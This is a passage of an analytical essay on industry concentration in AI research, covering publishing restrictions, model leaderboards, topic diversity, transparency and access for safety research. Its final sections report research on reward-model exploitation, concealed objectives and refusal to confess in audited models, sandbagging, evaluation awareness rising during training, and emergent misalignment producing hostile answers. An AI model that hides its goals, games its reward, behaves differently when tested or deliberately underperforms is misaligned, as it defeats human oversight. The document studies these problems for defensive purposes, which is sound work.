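At least one company provides direct evidence for the second explanation. In spring 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. The newspaper spoke to seven current and former scientists there, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Under the new rules, "strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months, and researchers often had to convince several staff members that a paper was worth publishing. "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now," said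 one researcher quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025).

Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that researchers told the newspaper DeepMind had held back work in which Google's models did worse and work that revealed weaknesses in OpenAI's models. These alleged decisions had little to do with protecting inventions. DeepMind replied that its process tells researchers early on what they can publish and that it still publishes hundreds of papers a year, according to Joshua Berkowitz's summary of the report.

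All of this comes from a single newspaper investigation of one company, based mostly on anonymous sources. I still expect the general pattern to be right, because the incentives are strong. Besiroglu and colleagues say that publishing attracts recruits and investors, advertises a company's technical skill, and can stop a competitor from patenting the same idea. The main reason not to publish is that rivals can copy what they read. A company that weighs these reasons will keep publishing many papers but withhold the few that would help its competitors most.

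These restrictions have a limited effect on paper counts. A six-month delay lowers the count once, when the rule takes effect, and after that papers appear at the usual rate. If DeepMind withholds ten papers out of several hundred, the total barely changes, even if one of the ten is as important as the transformer paper. So the count of industry papers may be roughly right while estimates of industry's share of the important ideas are too low. The restrictions reported in 2025 also can't easily explain why industry's share of conference papers stopped growing between 2020 and 2022, unless similar practices began years earlier.

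Paper counts also miss industry's contribution when academics build on company models and software. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture* quotes an NLP researcher who thought nobody could build a competitive system alone: "You have to start [with] the infrastructure that is there". If a university group adapts a company's open-weight model and writes a paper about it, a count by affiliation credits only the university.

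Some recent work in mathematics comes from AI models that companies have not released. In May 2026, OpenAI published a disproof of the Erdős unit-distance conjecture, which an unreleased model had found during testing. It later published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a selection of results on long-standing open problems. Anthropic and Google have also reported mathematical advances (Axios, *AI is changing math*, 2026). In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts from a model that nobody outside the company can use.

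Other mathematicians can check the proofs, and OpenAI supplied many of them in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each step. But the method that produced the proofs isn't public, so mathematicians can't try the model on their own problems or find out how many attempts failed for each one that worked.

It is hard to say whether a count of AI papers should include these manuscripts. They are about mathematics, so it would probably leave them out, although producing them is surely leading work in AI. If it did include them, this single release would equal almost half of the roughly 1,500 company-only AI papers that Färber and Tampakis found for the decade to 2021. Counting papers is a much less useful measure of research when a company can produce hundreds with one model than it was when each one took a group of people months to write.

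### Turnover among the leaders

If industry produces nearly all the leading models, it matters whether one company dominates or several compete. The best evidence is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into a single score. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The lead has changed hands 17 times since Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. The median lead lasted about seven weeks.

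A new leader is often the same company's next model, so the competition is less open than it looks. Judging by the scores in Epoch AI's table, OpenAI had the top model for almost the whole period from August 2025 to mid-June 2026. GPT-5 Pro replaced GPT-5 in first place, and GPT-5.5 Pro later replaced GPT-5.4 Pro. The clearest interruption was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which led for about three weeks before OpenAI released GPT-5.2.

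Many of these leads were also too small to mean much. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0, but each score has a margin of error of several points, so it is fairer to call this a tie.

Companies do lose ground, however. Google's Gemini 3 beat all its rivals in late 2025, prompting OpenAI to declare a "code red", an internal emergency. By August 2026, Fortune (2026) was reporting that Google's models couldn't compete with the best American ones. In early September, Artificial Analysis (2026), which runs a separate index, ranked Anthropic first, OpenAI second and Meta third, so Google was fourth at best.

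Google fell even though it wasn't short of chips. Epoch AI estimated that Google DeepMind had nearly as much compute as OpenAI at the end of 2025, and more than Anthropic. This is another sign that compute alone doesn't determine a developer's place among the leaders.

Google produced 191 notable models between 2014 and 2025, more than Meta (86), OpenAI (59) and Microsoft (42) combined, but in 2025 OpenAI was ahead of Google, and Meta produced only three. The top three that year, OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, produced 42 of the 95 models, or 44%, so industry is concentrated, but no single company is close to a monopoly.

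### What Chinese developers add

American organisations contributed to 50 of the notable models of 2025, and Chinese organisations to 30. South Korea had five, and Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom had one each. These figures are a bit arbitrary, because Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind's models as American even though the company has its headquarters in London.

The table shows the best score for each of nine developers in Epoch AI's data, which ran to mid-June 2026 and so did not include GPT-6 Astra.

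| Developer | Country | Model | Release | Score (interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | US | GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.3 (158.4–170.3) |
| Anthropic | US | Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 161.0 (158.2–169.2) |
| Google | US | Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 155.1 (152.5–163.0) |
| Meta | US | Muse Spark | April 2026 | 154.6 (151.1–162.4) |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | 153.2 (150.8–160.4) |
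| Z.ai | China | GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 152.7 (149.0–159.7) |
| Moonshot | China | Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.4 (148.6–158.0) |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 149.7 (146.9–156.9) |
| xAI | US | Grok 4.3 Beta | April 2026 | 148.9 (146.2–155.3) |

The best Chinese model was about eight points behind the best American one. Gemini 3 Pro had reached almost the same score as Qwen3.7-Max six months earlier, which suggests a lag of about half a year, though the intervals are wide enough that it could be considerably shorter or longer. Counting Chinese developers roughly doubles the number of companies near the frontier, but none of them has taken the lead. Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek released the weights of their models in the table, while the top four American developers did not.

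They have also got close with far less compute. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V3.2, from December 2025, took 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Grok 4, from July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶, roughly 120 times as much, and the two scored within half a point of each other. The Grok 4 estimate is speculative, and neither figure includes experiments before the final run. DeepSeek also had five more months to learn from others' work. But even if the ratio is several times too high, the comparison shows that a follower can match a recent leader with much less compute.

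That budget is still far beyond a university group. At the speed assumed earlier, four H100s would take more than 80 years to perform 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. China was once a partial exception to industry's dominance, as its research organisations produced a notable fraction of the large models made outside companies. Besiroglu and colleagues attribute this to state-sponsored laboratories such as the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which gave researchers unusually generous funding and compute. By 2026, all four Chinese developers in the table were companies.

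## Does concentration change what is studied and who checks it?

Companies build almost all of the leading AI models, and this could affect the rest of research in two ways. Companies may favour methods that suit their products and machines, so the field tries fewer ideas. They may also keep code and data to themselves, so outsiders can't check their results. The evidence for the second effect is stronger, partly because unreleased code and data are easier to notice than ideas the field never tried.

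### Measuring the range of topics

Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, measured the diversity of about 110,000 AI preprints posted on arXiv up to August 2020. They worried about lock-in, where a technology becomes hard to leave because people have already invested in it. The usual example is the QWERTY keyboard, which was designed to stop typewriters from jamming and survived the move to computers because so many typists had learned it. Deep learning could become locked in too if hardly anyone keeps working on the alternatives.

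A program grouped words into topics according to which words appeared in the same abstracts. It found 750 topics, and the researchers removed 193 that were too generic or too hard to interpret. Each paper then had a mix of topics, such as 60% medical imaging and 40% GPU software, and adding up the mixes gave each topic's share of the field. They used three kinds of measure:

- Balance is how evenly the work is spread over the topics. One version adds up the squares of the shares, Σ pᵢ², which gives a higher total when a few topics dominate.
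- Weitzman diversity is how different the topics are from one another, however many papers each has.
- Rao-Stirling diversity combines the two as Σ pᵢpⱼdᵢⱼ, where dᵢⱼ is the distance between topics i and j. Two topics are close if they often occur in the same papers.

Suppose a field has two topics of equal size. If they are closely related, with a distance of 0.2, the Rao-Stirling score is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.1. At a distance of 0.8, the score is 0.4. If one of the two distant topics then grows to 90% of the work, the score falls to 0.144, but Weitzman diversity stays the same.

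Two measures of topic diversity, balance and Rao-Stirling diversity, rose strongly after 2012 and stagnated from 2017. A third, Weitzman diversity, rose earlier and then mostly levelled off. The general pattern held with a different topic program and with the same number of papers drawn from every year. So the range of topics stopped widening, but the evidence that it narrowed is weak. Diversity initially increased when deep learning arrived, as people tried it on new problems.

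### Companies and elite universities

Klinger and colleagues compared papers from after 2015 that had a company author with papers that had none. They drew 30 random samples of 1,000 papers from each group, and the company papers were less diverse on every measure.

A few very active companies could produce that result, so the researchers also ran a regression on 188 organisations with at least 75 AI papers each. It covered 2018 to 2020 and adjusted for the year and the number of papers. Across nine versions of the diversity measures, the estimated effect of being a company on diversity ranged from −0.31 to +0.04, apparently in standard deviations. Eight of the nine estimates were negative, but only two were more than twice their standard error. The published table marks all nine as statistically significant, including some with t-values below 1, which must be a mistake.

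The table also has larger estimates, down to −0.72, from a model that gives every organisation its own constant. These mean very little. No company became a university between 2018 and 2020, so the model can't separate the effect of being a company from each organisation's other fixed characteristics. A typical company's research is probably narrower than that of a university with the same output, but the difference is small and uncertain.

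The result for elite universities is weaker still. After the adjustment for output, the narrowest organisations included MIT, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley, along with Google and Microsoft. Klinger and colleagues note that these universities work closely with companies, but warn that the margins of error are very wide. All six organisations might also look narrow simply because they publish so many AI papers. In the model, diversity keeps rising with the logarithm of output, but an organisation that already covers most topics has little room to become more diverse.

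Papers with and without company authors differ more clearly in their subjects than in their diversity scores. Companies did relatively more work on recommendation systems, online advertising, GPU software and reinforcement learning. Papers without a company author more often dealt with medical imaging, healthcare, epidemics, law and ethics, and with methods other than deep learning. But companies were over-represented in research on at least one kind of risk, adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool a model.

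To have caused the stagnation after 2017, companies would have had to influence everyone else, because they made up only about 10% of the institutional participation in these papers and their share hadn't risen much in the years before 2020. Company papers did get about twice as many citations, even after adjustment for year and topic, but we can't tell from citations whether companies set the agenda or joined a popular one. Researchers could test this by following people who began working with companies and checking whether their own topics narrowed.

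It's also unclear how much diversity is desirable. Klinger and colleagues acknowledge that some academics may stick with older methods because they lack the skills or machines for newer ones. Giving those academics GPUs could then make AI research less diverse, even if it made the research better.

### The hardware lottery

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) argues that the available hardware and software can determine which research ideas look good. An idea wins the hardware lottery if it succeeds because it suits those tools rather than because it is better than the alternatives.

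Hooker's main example is deep learning. Researchers invented back-propagation, the method behind the backward pass, in 1963 and reinvented it in 1976 and 1988. By 1989 they had combined it with the kind of network that later won the ImageNet contest. Yet the field took about three decades to accept deep networks as promising. She attributes much of the delay to CPUs, which fetch their data through a single channel and so slow down on large networks. In 2012, a Google project used 16,000 CPU cores to recognise cats. A year later, another project solved the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

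Software had a similar effect. Until the mid-1990s, AI students were expected to learn LISP or Prolog, languages well suited to logical rules but awkward for neural networks. That probably helped keep rule-based AI popular.

Capsule networks may be a more recent example of a method held back by hardware. These image networks are designed to cope better with rotated objects and with the arrangement of an object's parts. They run reasonably well on CPUs but very badly on GPUs and Google's TPUs, so they are hard to test at the scale on which ordinary networks are judged. A new chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two or three years to develop, and it pays off only if people use it for more than three years. Chipmakers therefore design for models that already have commercial uses. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that hardware optimised for transformers could also lead the field to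 neglect text diffusion, which refines a whole passage in steps instead of writing one token at a time.

The argument is persuasive as history but, as Hooker admits, hard to test, because nobody knows how capsule networks would perform on chips made for them. Deep learning eventually succeeded on chips intended for video games, so losing the lottery can mean a long delay rather than permanent failure.

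Unequal access to compute is only part of this problem. Even if a university had a thousand GPUs, they would still run transformers better than capsule networks. Concentration matters more for the next generation of chips, since the companies that buy the most have the most influence over what chipmakers build. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that researchers write algorithms for hardware that isn't widely available yet, which would help create a market for it. A small group can write such an algorithm, but it can't promise a chipmaker many orders.

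### Convergence on language models

Klinger and colleagues' data end two years before ChatGPT was released. Since then, the field has moved quickly towards one family of methods. By Hao and colleagues' count, the share of papers about foundation models rose from about 2% in 2022 to 35% in 2024.

The 2022 figure looks too low. Besiroglu and colleagues found that papers studying BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, alone made up about 3% of NeurIPS papers in 2021. The term "foundation model" dates only from 2021, so a search might well miss earlier work that didn't use it. Even if the true 2022 share was 10%, it more than tripled in two years.

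Papers that share a method can cover different topics. One paper may apply foundation models to proteins and another to court judgments, and a topic count would class them as quite different. But lock-in depends on the method. If large language models turn out to have a flaw that more data and compute can't fix, it will affect both the protein researchers and the legal researchers. It would be useful to repeat Klinger and colleagues' measurements on papers from 2023 onwards, with separate scores for methods and applications.

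### Who releases code

Other researchers can check a new model much more easily if they have its code. Besiroglu and colleagues took a random sample of 565 NeurIPS papers and found 94 that presented new models, 69 of which (73%) had released code. They then estimated how the odds of release changed with the share of authors from industry, adjusting for the year and the number of authors.

Entirely academic teams released their code 81.4% of the time, or about 4.4 papers with code for every one without. The odds of release for a paper written entirely by industry researchers were about 22% as high, which works out to a 49% chance.

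The sample is small, so the estimate is very uncertain. The published standard error implies a 95% interval from about 5% to 90% of the academic odds, so all-industry teams might release their code between 19% and 80% of the time. The paper's main text describes industry teams as "about 32% less likely" to release code, but 32 is the gap in percentage points between 81% and 49%, which is a relative fall of 40%.

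Both groups were becoming more open. The odds of release in 2021 were more than eight times those in the baseline year, apparently 2017. An all-industry paper from 2021 therefore had better odds of release than an all-academic paper from the start of the period. The data don't cover the more commercial years after 2021.

### What the largest developers disclose

More recent evidence covers companies' main products instead of conference papers. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, giving one point for each piece of information a company disclosed well enough. Seven companies wrote their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six with help from an AI agent. Two people independently scored every indicator and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then object or add information,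 which raised the average score by almost ten points.

| Part of the index | Indicators | Average score | Share of possible points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building the model (data, compute, code) | 34 | 9.2 | 27% |
| The model itself (properties, access, testing, release) | 30 | 13.8 | 46% |
| Use after release (users, policies, monitoring) | 36 | 17.8 | 49% |

The average total score was 40.69. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues think large companies want to avoid a very bad score but have little to gain from a very good one.

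No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests used to evaluate its model. This makes benchmark results hard to check, because a model that saw the questions during training can score well without having the ability the test is meant to measure, and outsiders without the training data have trouble telling whether that happened.

The average was 17 points higher in 2024, at 58, but the two averages are not directly comparable. The researchers replaced 55 of the indicators, changed 36 and kept only nine, and they made several of them stricter. They also added companies such as xAI. A better sign of decline is that only 7 of the 23 companies they contacted in 2025 prepared reports, compared with 14 of 19 in 2024. Some companies also stopped disclosing information they had published before. AI21 Labs, one of the most transparent companies in the index, published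 its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

The leading developers have also become more secretive about basic facts. According to Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration of several of their most resource-intensive models. Outsiders can still estimate training compute, but without parameter counts and dataset sizes they can't easily tell whether a better model came from a better method or just a larger training run. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026) reports that in 2025 companies most often released notable models through an online service and rarely shared the training code.

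This evidence does not prove that concentration causes secrecy. The transparency index excludes universities and non-profits, so it has no comparison group. IBM's score shows that a company can disclose nearly everything, though IBM risks less by doing so than a company whose rivals want to copy its best model.

### Testing inside and outside companies

Companies check their own models. They can see how a system behaves with millions of users, which a university can't, and they have an incentive to find faults because a model with fewer of them is worth more. Besiroglu and colleagues doubt that this incentive is strong enough. Customers often can't judge the risks, harms such as a loss of trust in online information fall mostly on other people, and a company that tests for longer may lose its lead.

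Companies may also be reluctant to publish what they find. In 2020, Google opposed the publication of a paper that some of its researchers had co-written on the risks of large language models. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, two of its leading ethics researchers, left soon afterwards. Klinger and colleagues describe both departures as dismissals, while Google said Gebru had resigned. The paper came out in 2021. This is only one case, but it fits later reports that Google DeepMind held back unflattering results.

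### How academics have adapted

Academics can still do a lot with models that companies release. BERT is the best-documented case. Training a medium or large version from scratch could already cost too much for an academic project, but adapting or analysing the finished model was far cheaper. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the number of NeurIPS papers studying BERT models more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, to 65, excluding papers that used BERT only for comparison. They did not separate academic papers from industry ones, so it is unclear who was studying BERT.

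Togelius and Yannakakis (2023) offer more options in *Choose Your Weapon*, an essay advising academics who feel they can't keep up. They suggest testing ideas on small models or toy problems, reusing released models, and analysing existing systems instead of building new ones. They also suggest working on specialised applications, problems that few people care about yet, ideas that seem unlikely to work, and research that companies would avoid because it might embarrass them.

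Much of this small-scale work saves money and is also good science, because small experiments are easier to control and repeat. The main risk is that a result from a small model may not hold for a large one, and the academic who found it can't afford to check.

Academic work also seems to differ from industry work in a useful way. *The Complementary Contributions of Academia and Industry to AI Research* (Liang et al., 2024) compared papers from the previous 25 years, most of them written by academic teams. Papers by industry-only teams were more likely to be highly cited and several times more likely to present a state-of-the-art model, while academic papers were more often novel. These differences remained after adjusting for subfield, team size, seniority and prestige.

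The study supports the idea that universities explore while companies develop what works, although novel papers aren't necessarily good ones. But papers by joint university and company teams looked more like industry's and lacked the novelty of purely academic work. Such collaborations are common. In Klinger and colleagues' data, 60% of the company papers also had an author from an educational institution.

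### Division of labour or dependence?

"Division of labour" is mostly a fair description of how companies and universities choose topics. It makes sense for companies to study recommendation systems and for universities to study medical scans, and nobody needs a company's permission to work on an unfashionable idea. But large tests of unfashionable methods are too expensive for universities, and companies with a working product have little reason to pay for them. If a successor to deep learning only looks good at a large scale, neither side is well placed to find it.

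Academics' ability to check models appears to depend heavily on what companies release. They could study BERT because Google chose to release it. Companies benefit from releasing models because outsiders find faults, suggest improvements and get used to the company's tools, which makes them easier to hire. But a company will tend to release the models it wants other people to improve, which may not be the ones that most need checking. The top American developers keep their best models closed, so several of the strongest models that a university group can download come from Chinese companies. A business decision or a new law in another country could end that supply.

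Even an open release often leaves out part of what a researcher needs. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with a full account of the training data. Fuller releases are possible, since a public consortium in Switzerland has published a model with its weights, data and training code.

A researcher who has only a model's weights can still test it in ways its developer didn't plan and publish the results without asking anyone. If the model is closed, the developer decides how much outsiders can see and can change that decision later.

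## Which safety research needs a frontier model?

Safety researchers try to make AI systems behave as intended and to detect when they don't. They can do much of this work on open-weight models, which anyone can download, even when studying failures that people first noticed in closed models. They need a frontier model, and usually its developer's help, to study how that model's training went, how people use it, or abilities that no open-weight model has yet.

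### The argument for frontier models

The case for doing safety research at the frontier has three premises:

1. Some dangerous properties appear only in the most capable models.
2. Findings from weaker models may not carry over to stronger ones.
3. Only a few companies can train the most capable models.

Supporters conclude that the safety research that matters most has to happen inside those companies.

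The best-known version is Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), which says "it's necessary to do safety research on 'frontier' AI systems" and calls this a major reason for the company's existence. It gives four more specific reasons:

- The most serious problems might arise only in systems close to human level.
- Some safety methods work only on large models. One is Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers using a list of written principles. Another is debate, in which models argue against each other in front of a judge.
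- Researchers need to know how problems and methods change as models grow.
- If large models turn out to be very dangerous, convincing evidence of that will have to come from large models.

Anthropic adds in a footnote that using a model through an online service isn't enough for interpretability (the study of a network's internal workings), fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) or reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). It says it has to develop its own systems for this work.

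Some of these reasons are weaker than they were in 2023. Constitutional AI needs a model above a fixed level of capability, while the best models keep improving. GPT-4, the best model of March 2023, scores about 126 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the open-weight Kimi K2.6 scores about 152. Anyone with enough hardware can now try these methods on a much better model than existed when Anthropic made the argument. Studying how problems change with model size takes a range of models, most of them well below the frontier. The reasons about near-human systems and evidence of danger have weakened less, because both concern the strongest models of the time.

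Anthropic's essay also proposes experiments on small models, in which researchers would train deception and other dangerous traits into models too weak to do harm. It rules out doing this with models capable of serious harm. The plan makes sense only if some findings from weak models also apply to strong ones.

*The Checklist*, a later essay from inside Anthropic, restates the company's general position that its safety work "depends in large part on our access to frontier technology." It lists a shortage of compute and a botched training run among the things that could end that access.

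In *Anthropic*, his published notes on the 2023 essay, Matuschak finds the essay unpersuasive because it barely mentions incentives. Founders, funders and employees all stand to gain from moving faster, and the essay doesn't explain why they would resist. He also asks how Anthropic's work would affect other laboratories, and whether they would pay attention to the safety research it publishes. The essay acknowledges that safety-motivated work could speed up the release of dangerous technology, but treats this as a tradeoff for the company to weigh.

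Incentives came up again in the 2026 dispute over open-weight models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models, while researchers and others replied that science needs broad access. Axios notes that closed laboratories would benefit from more scrutiny of open models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then wrote that the company had never called for a ban, and that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are a public good that is valuable to researchers. But he rejected the claim that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, and said testing should settle such questions.

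Even if all three premises are true, they only show who can build frontier models, and a company can let outsiders examine a model it has built. The conclusion follows only with a fourth premise, that outsiders can't get the access the research requires. Whether that is true depends on the type of research.

### What each kind of research needs

Black-box access means a researcher can only send a model inputs and read its outputs. White-box access means a researcher can inspect or change the model's parameters and internal activity. The compute entries below are rough estimates.

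| Research | Access | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural tests | Black-box access; the model's full written reasoning helps | Little hardware; tens to thousands of dollars' worth of model use |
| Interpretability | White-box access | One H100 for a model with 32 billion parameters; more than eight for the largest open-weight models |
| Fine-tuning studies | Weights, or a developer's fine-tuning service | One GPU for a cheap method at 32 billion parameters; about eight H100s to change every parameter |
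| Audits for hidden objectives | Black-box access at least; weights and training data help | Two H100s for a model with 70 billion parameters, plus the cost of any AI investigators |
| Changes to training itself | Weights, training code and data, and snapshots saved during training | One GPU for a small model; 10²⁶ FLOP or more for a frontier run |
| Study of real use | Records of what users ask and what the model answers | Modest; enough to sort the records |

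Memory is often a bigger obstacle than arithmetic for research that needs a model's weights. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 32 billion parameters needs 64 gigabytes (GB), which fits on one H100 with 80 GB. Fine-tuning the whole model takes about 16 bytes per parameter, because the machine also has to store how each parameter should change and a running record of earlier changes. The total is about 512 GB, most of the memory of eight H100s.

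Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids most of this cost. It leaves each large table of weights W as it is and learns a correction to it, so the model uses

W + BA

where B is a tall, thin table and A is a short, wide one. If W has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, it contains 25 million numbers. With a rank of 32, B and A have 32 columns and 32 rows, or 2 × 5,000 × 32 = 320,000 numbers in total. The researcher trains about 1.3% as many numbers.

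The hardware researchers use is consistent with this arithmetic. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, fine-tuned models with 32 billion parameters at the University of Oxford. LoRA needed a single GB10, the GPU in a small desktop machine, and changing every parameter needed eight H100s. The training itself takes little computation. If each of their 6,000 training examples had about 500 tokens, one pass through them would take 6 × (3.2 × 10¹⁰) × (3 × 10⁶), or about 5.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. One H100 could do that in less than half an hour at the speed assumed earlier.

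An academic with four H100 GPUs can examine a mid-sized open-weight model closely but has to rent machines for the largest and best ones. DeepSeek-V3.1, for example, has 671 billion parameters. At one byte each, they take up 671 GB, more than eight H100s can hold. Even at half a byte each, they don't quite fit on four.

Compute matters least for research on how people use models. The main constraint is access to records of their conversations, which only the company running the service has. Outsiders can ask volunteers to share their conversations, but volunteers may not be typical users. Open-weight models don't help much either, because people can run them privately without sending records to anyone.

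### Emergent misalignment

An important recent result in safety research came from outside the frontier labs. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models on 6,000 ordinary coding requests answered with insecure code. The examples never mentioned the security flaws or any wish to do harm. When the researchers then asked the models questions unrelated to code, some answers were hateful or expressed a wish to destroy humanity.

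An AI judge scored each answer for alignment and coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which excluded gibberish. According to Drake and Eberstadt's summary, the rate of misaligned answers was about 20% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and about 50% for the later GPT-4.1, but only 4.7% for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight model. When Drake and Eberstadt repeated the Qwen experiment, they got 6.6%, with a 95% interval of 4.3% to 10.1%.

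Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o through OpenAI's paid service, so they needed neither its weights nor a large cluster. The stronger model still helped, because strange answers are much harder to overlook or explain away when they appear one time in five than one time in twenty. But GPT-4o was not the best model even then, and it scores about 22 points below Kimi K2.6 on Epoch AI's index. Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, later produced the effect in models with only half a billion parameters by training them on other kinds of harmful data, such as bad medical advice.

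Researchers inside and outside the companies then looked for the mechanism. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found a pattern of internal activity in GPT-4o that corresponds to a "misaligned persona" and controls the effect. Outsiders couldn't have done that with GPT-4o, but they found related patterns in open-weight models and experimented on those.

Drake and Eberstadt, for example, extracted such a pattern from one Qwen2.5 model and added it to another that shared only its initial training. The second model gave misaligned answers 2.83% of the time, compared with about 1.1% when they added a random pattern. Removing the pattern from a model fine-tuned on openly harmful data cut its rate of misaligned answers from 21% to 10%. The first effect is small, but together the two experiments are fairly good evidence that the pattern helps cause the behaviour.

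*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) measured how models represented a question internally before any harmful fine-tuning. Those measurements explained 20% to 50% of the variation in how harmful the answers were after it. This study also needed access to model weights, and open-weight models such as Qwen2.5-32B were enough.

Zhang and colleagues still used closed models as tools, with Claude, GPT and Gemini models writing test questions and GPT models serving as judges. Researchers can sometimes use open-weight models for this work too. Drake and Eberstadt ran an open-weight judge on their own machine, and it agreed with GPT-4o about misalignment on 97.8% of 678 answers.

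### Looking for a hidden objective

An auditing game tests whether investigators can find a fault that someone deliberately put into a model. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes a game run by Anthropic. The company first taught a model about errors in the system that scores answers during training, then trained it to exploit some of them. The model came to pursue high scores in general, including in ways its training had never rewarded, and further training made it conceal this.

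Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams with its weights and training data found the hidden objective, while the team with only black-box access did not.

With only four teams, this result is weaker evidence for white-box access than it looks. If one team had failed for an unrelated reason, such as bad luck or less experience, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the black-box team. The successful teams also had both the weights and the training data. Reading the data may have helped as much as having the weights, or more, and most open-weight releases don't include the data.

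A larger experiment complicates the result. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 faulty versions of Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 70B. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests. They used two methods to train in each behaviour and two to train the model not to confess it (14 × 2 × 2 versions). An AI agent investigated each version 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of 11,648 investigations. The agent succeeded if one of its ten final guesses described the hidden behaviour.

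The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time using ordinary conversation alone. The best tools were black-box ones in which a second AI model generated many varied prompts. One of these raised success to 58.0% by having the model being tested continue raw text instead of answering as an assistant. White-box tools raised average success on the easiest group of models from 40.2% to 46.9%, but made the agent slightly worse on models with the stronger training against confessing. Useful evidence often confused the agent or led it to investigate the wrong thing.

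One hidden behaviour was scepticism towards AI regulation. In the easiest group, ordinary conversation revealed it in 1 of 16 attempts. A sparse autoencoder, which separates a network's internal activity into features that people can often interpret, raised this to 8 of 16, and the better black-box tools reached 15.

AuditBench is weak evidence that black-box access to a closed model would be enough. Its best tools depend on controlling the exact text the model receives, including text written as if by the assistant. Anyone with the weights can do this, but a company's online service may not allow it. The hidden behaviours also came from narrow fine-tuning and may be easier to find than faults that develop during normal training. A human expert, or a better AI investigator, might also make better use of the white-box tools.

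Sheshadri and colleagues mention another game by Taylor and colleagues (2025) in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests. Together, the results suggest that access beyond ordinary conversation helps, but the best kind depends on the fault and on how the model learned to hide it. None of the games shows that an auditor needs a frontier model to develop the methods. AuditBench's models are available to anyone, although some of their training data came from a non-public version of Claude trained to comply with all requests.

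### Evaluation awareness during a training run

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. A model that behaves well only when it expects a test can pass every test and still be unsafe, so developers need to know whether this ability is growing.

In 2025, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, worked with OpenAI on this question. Over one OpenAI training run, the share of cases in which the model wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. The true rate of evaluation awareness could be higher, because a model can recognise a test without writing that down.

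Outsiders could not have made this measurement alone, because OpenAI doesn't release snapshots from the middle of its training runs and hides its models' full written reasoning from customers. Someone testing the finished model might have found that it often behaved differently in tests, but not that the rate had risen tenfold during training.

More compute would not have solved the problem. Open-weight models now score about as high on Epoch AI's index as GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship from August 2025, so a well-funded outside group could train one further to test whether this kind of training can increase evaluation awareness. But only OpenAI's own snapshots could show when evaluation awareness rose in OpenAI's run, and comparing them with its training records is the most direct way to find out why.

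### Do findings carry over to larger models?

The second premise is the easiest to test, because researchers can repeat an experiment on models of different sizes. The most direct test so far concerns emergent misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) fine-tuned 13 models on insecure code and measured how much their alignment scores fell. Larger models' scores generally fell further, with a correlation of 0.67 between model size and the drop in score.

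Thirteen models is a small sample, and the 95% interval for the correlation runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.9. The relationship also depends on the models with more than 200 billion parameters. The smallest models, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, hardly changed, and one with 20 billion changed in the opposite direction. An earlier study found no significant relationship across models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. A researcher who tested only small models on insecure code might therefore have concluded that there was no problem.

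This supports the second premise, but it doesn't support doing the research inside a company. The experiment needed a large model, but anyone can download the weights of DeepSeek-V3.1, which showed the largest effect. Its score fell by 3.74 points, compared with 2.38 for GPT-4o.

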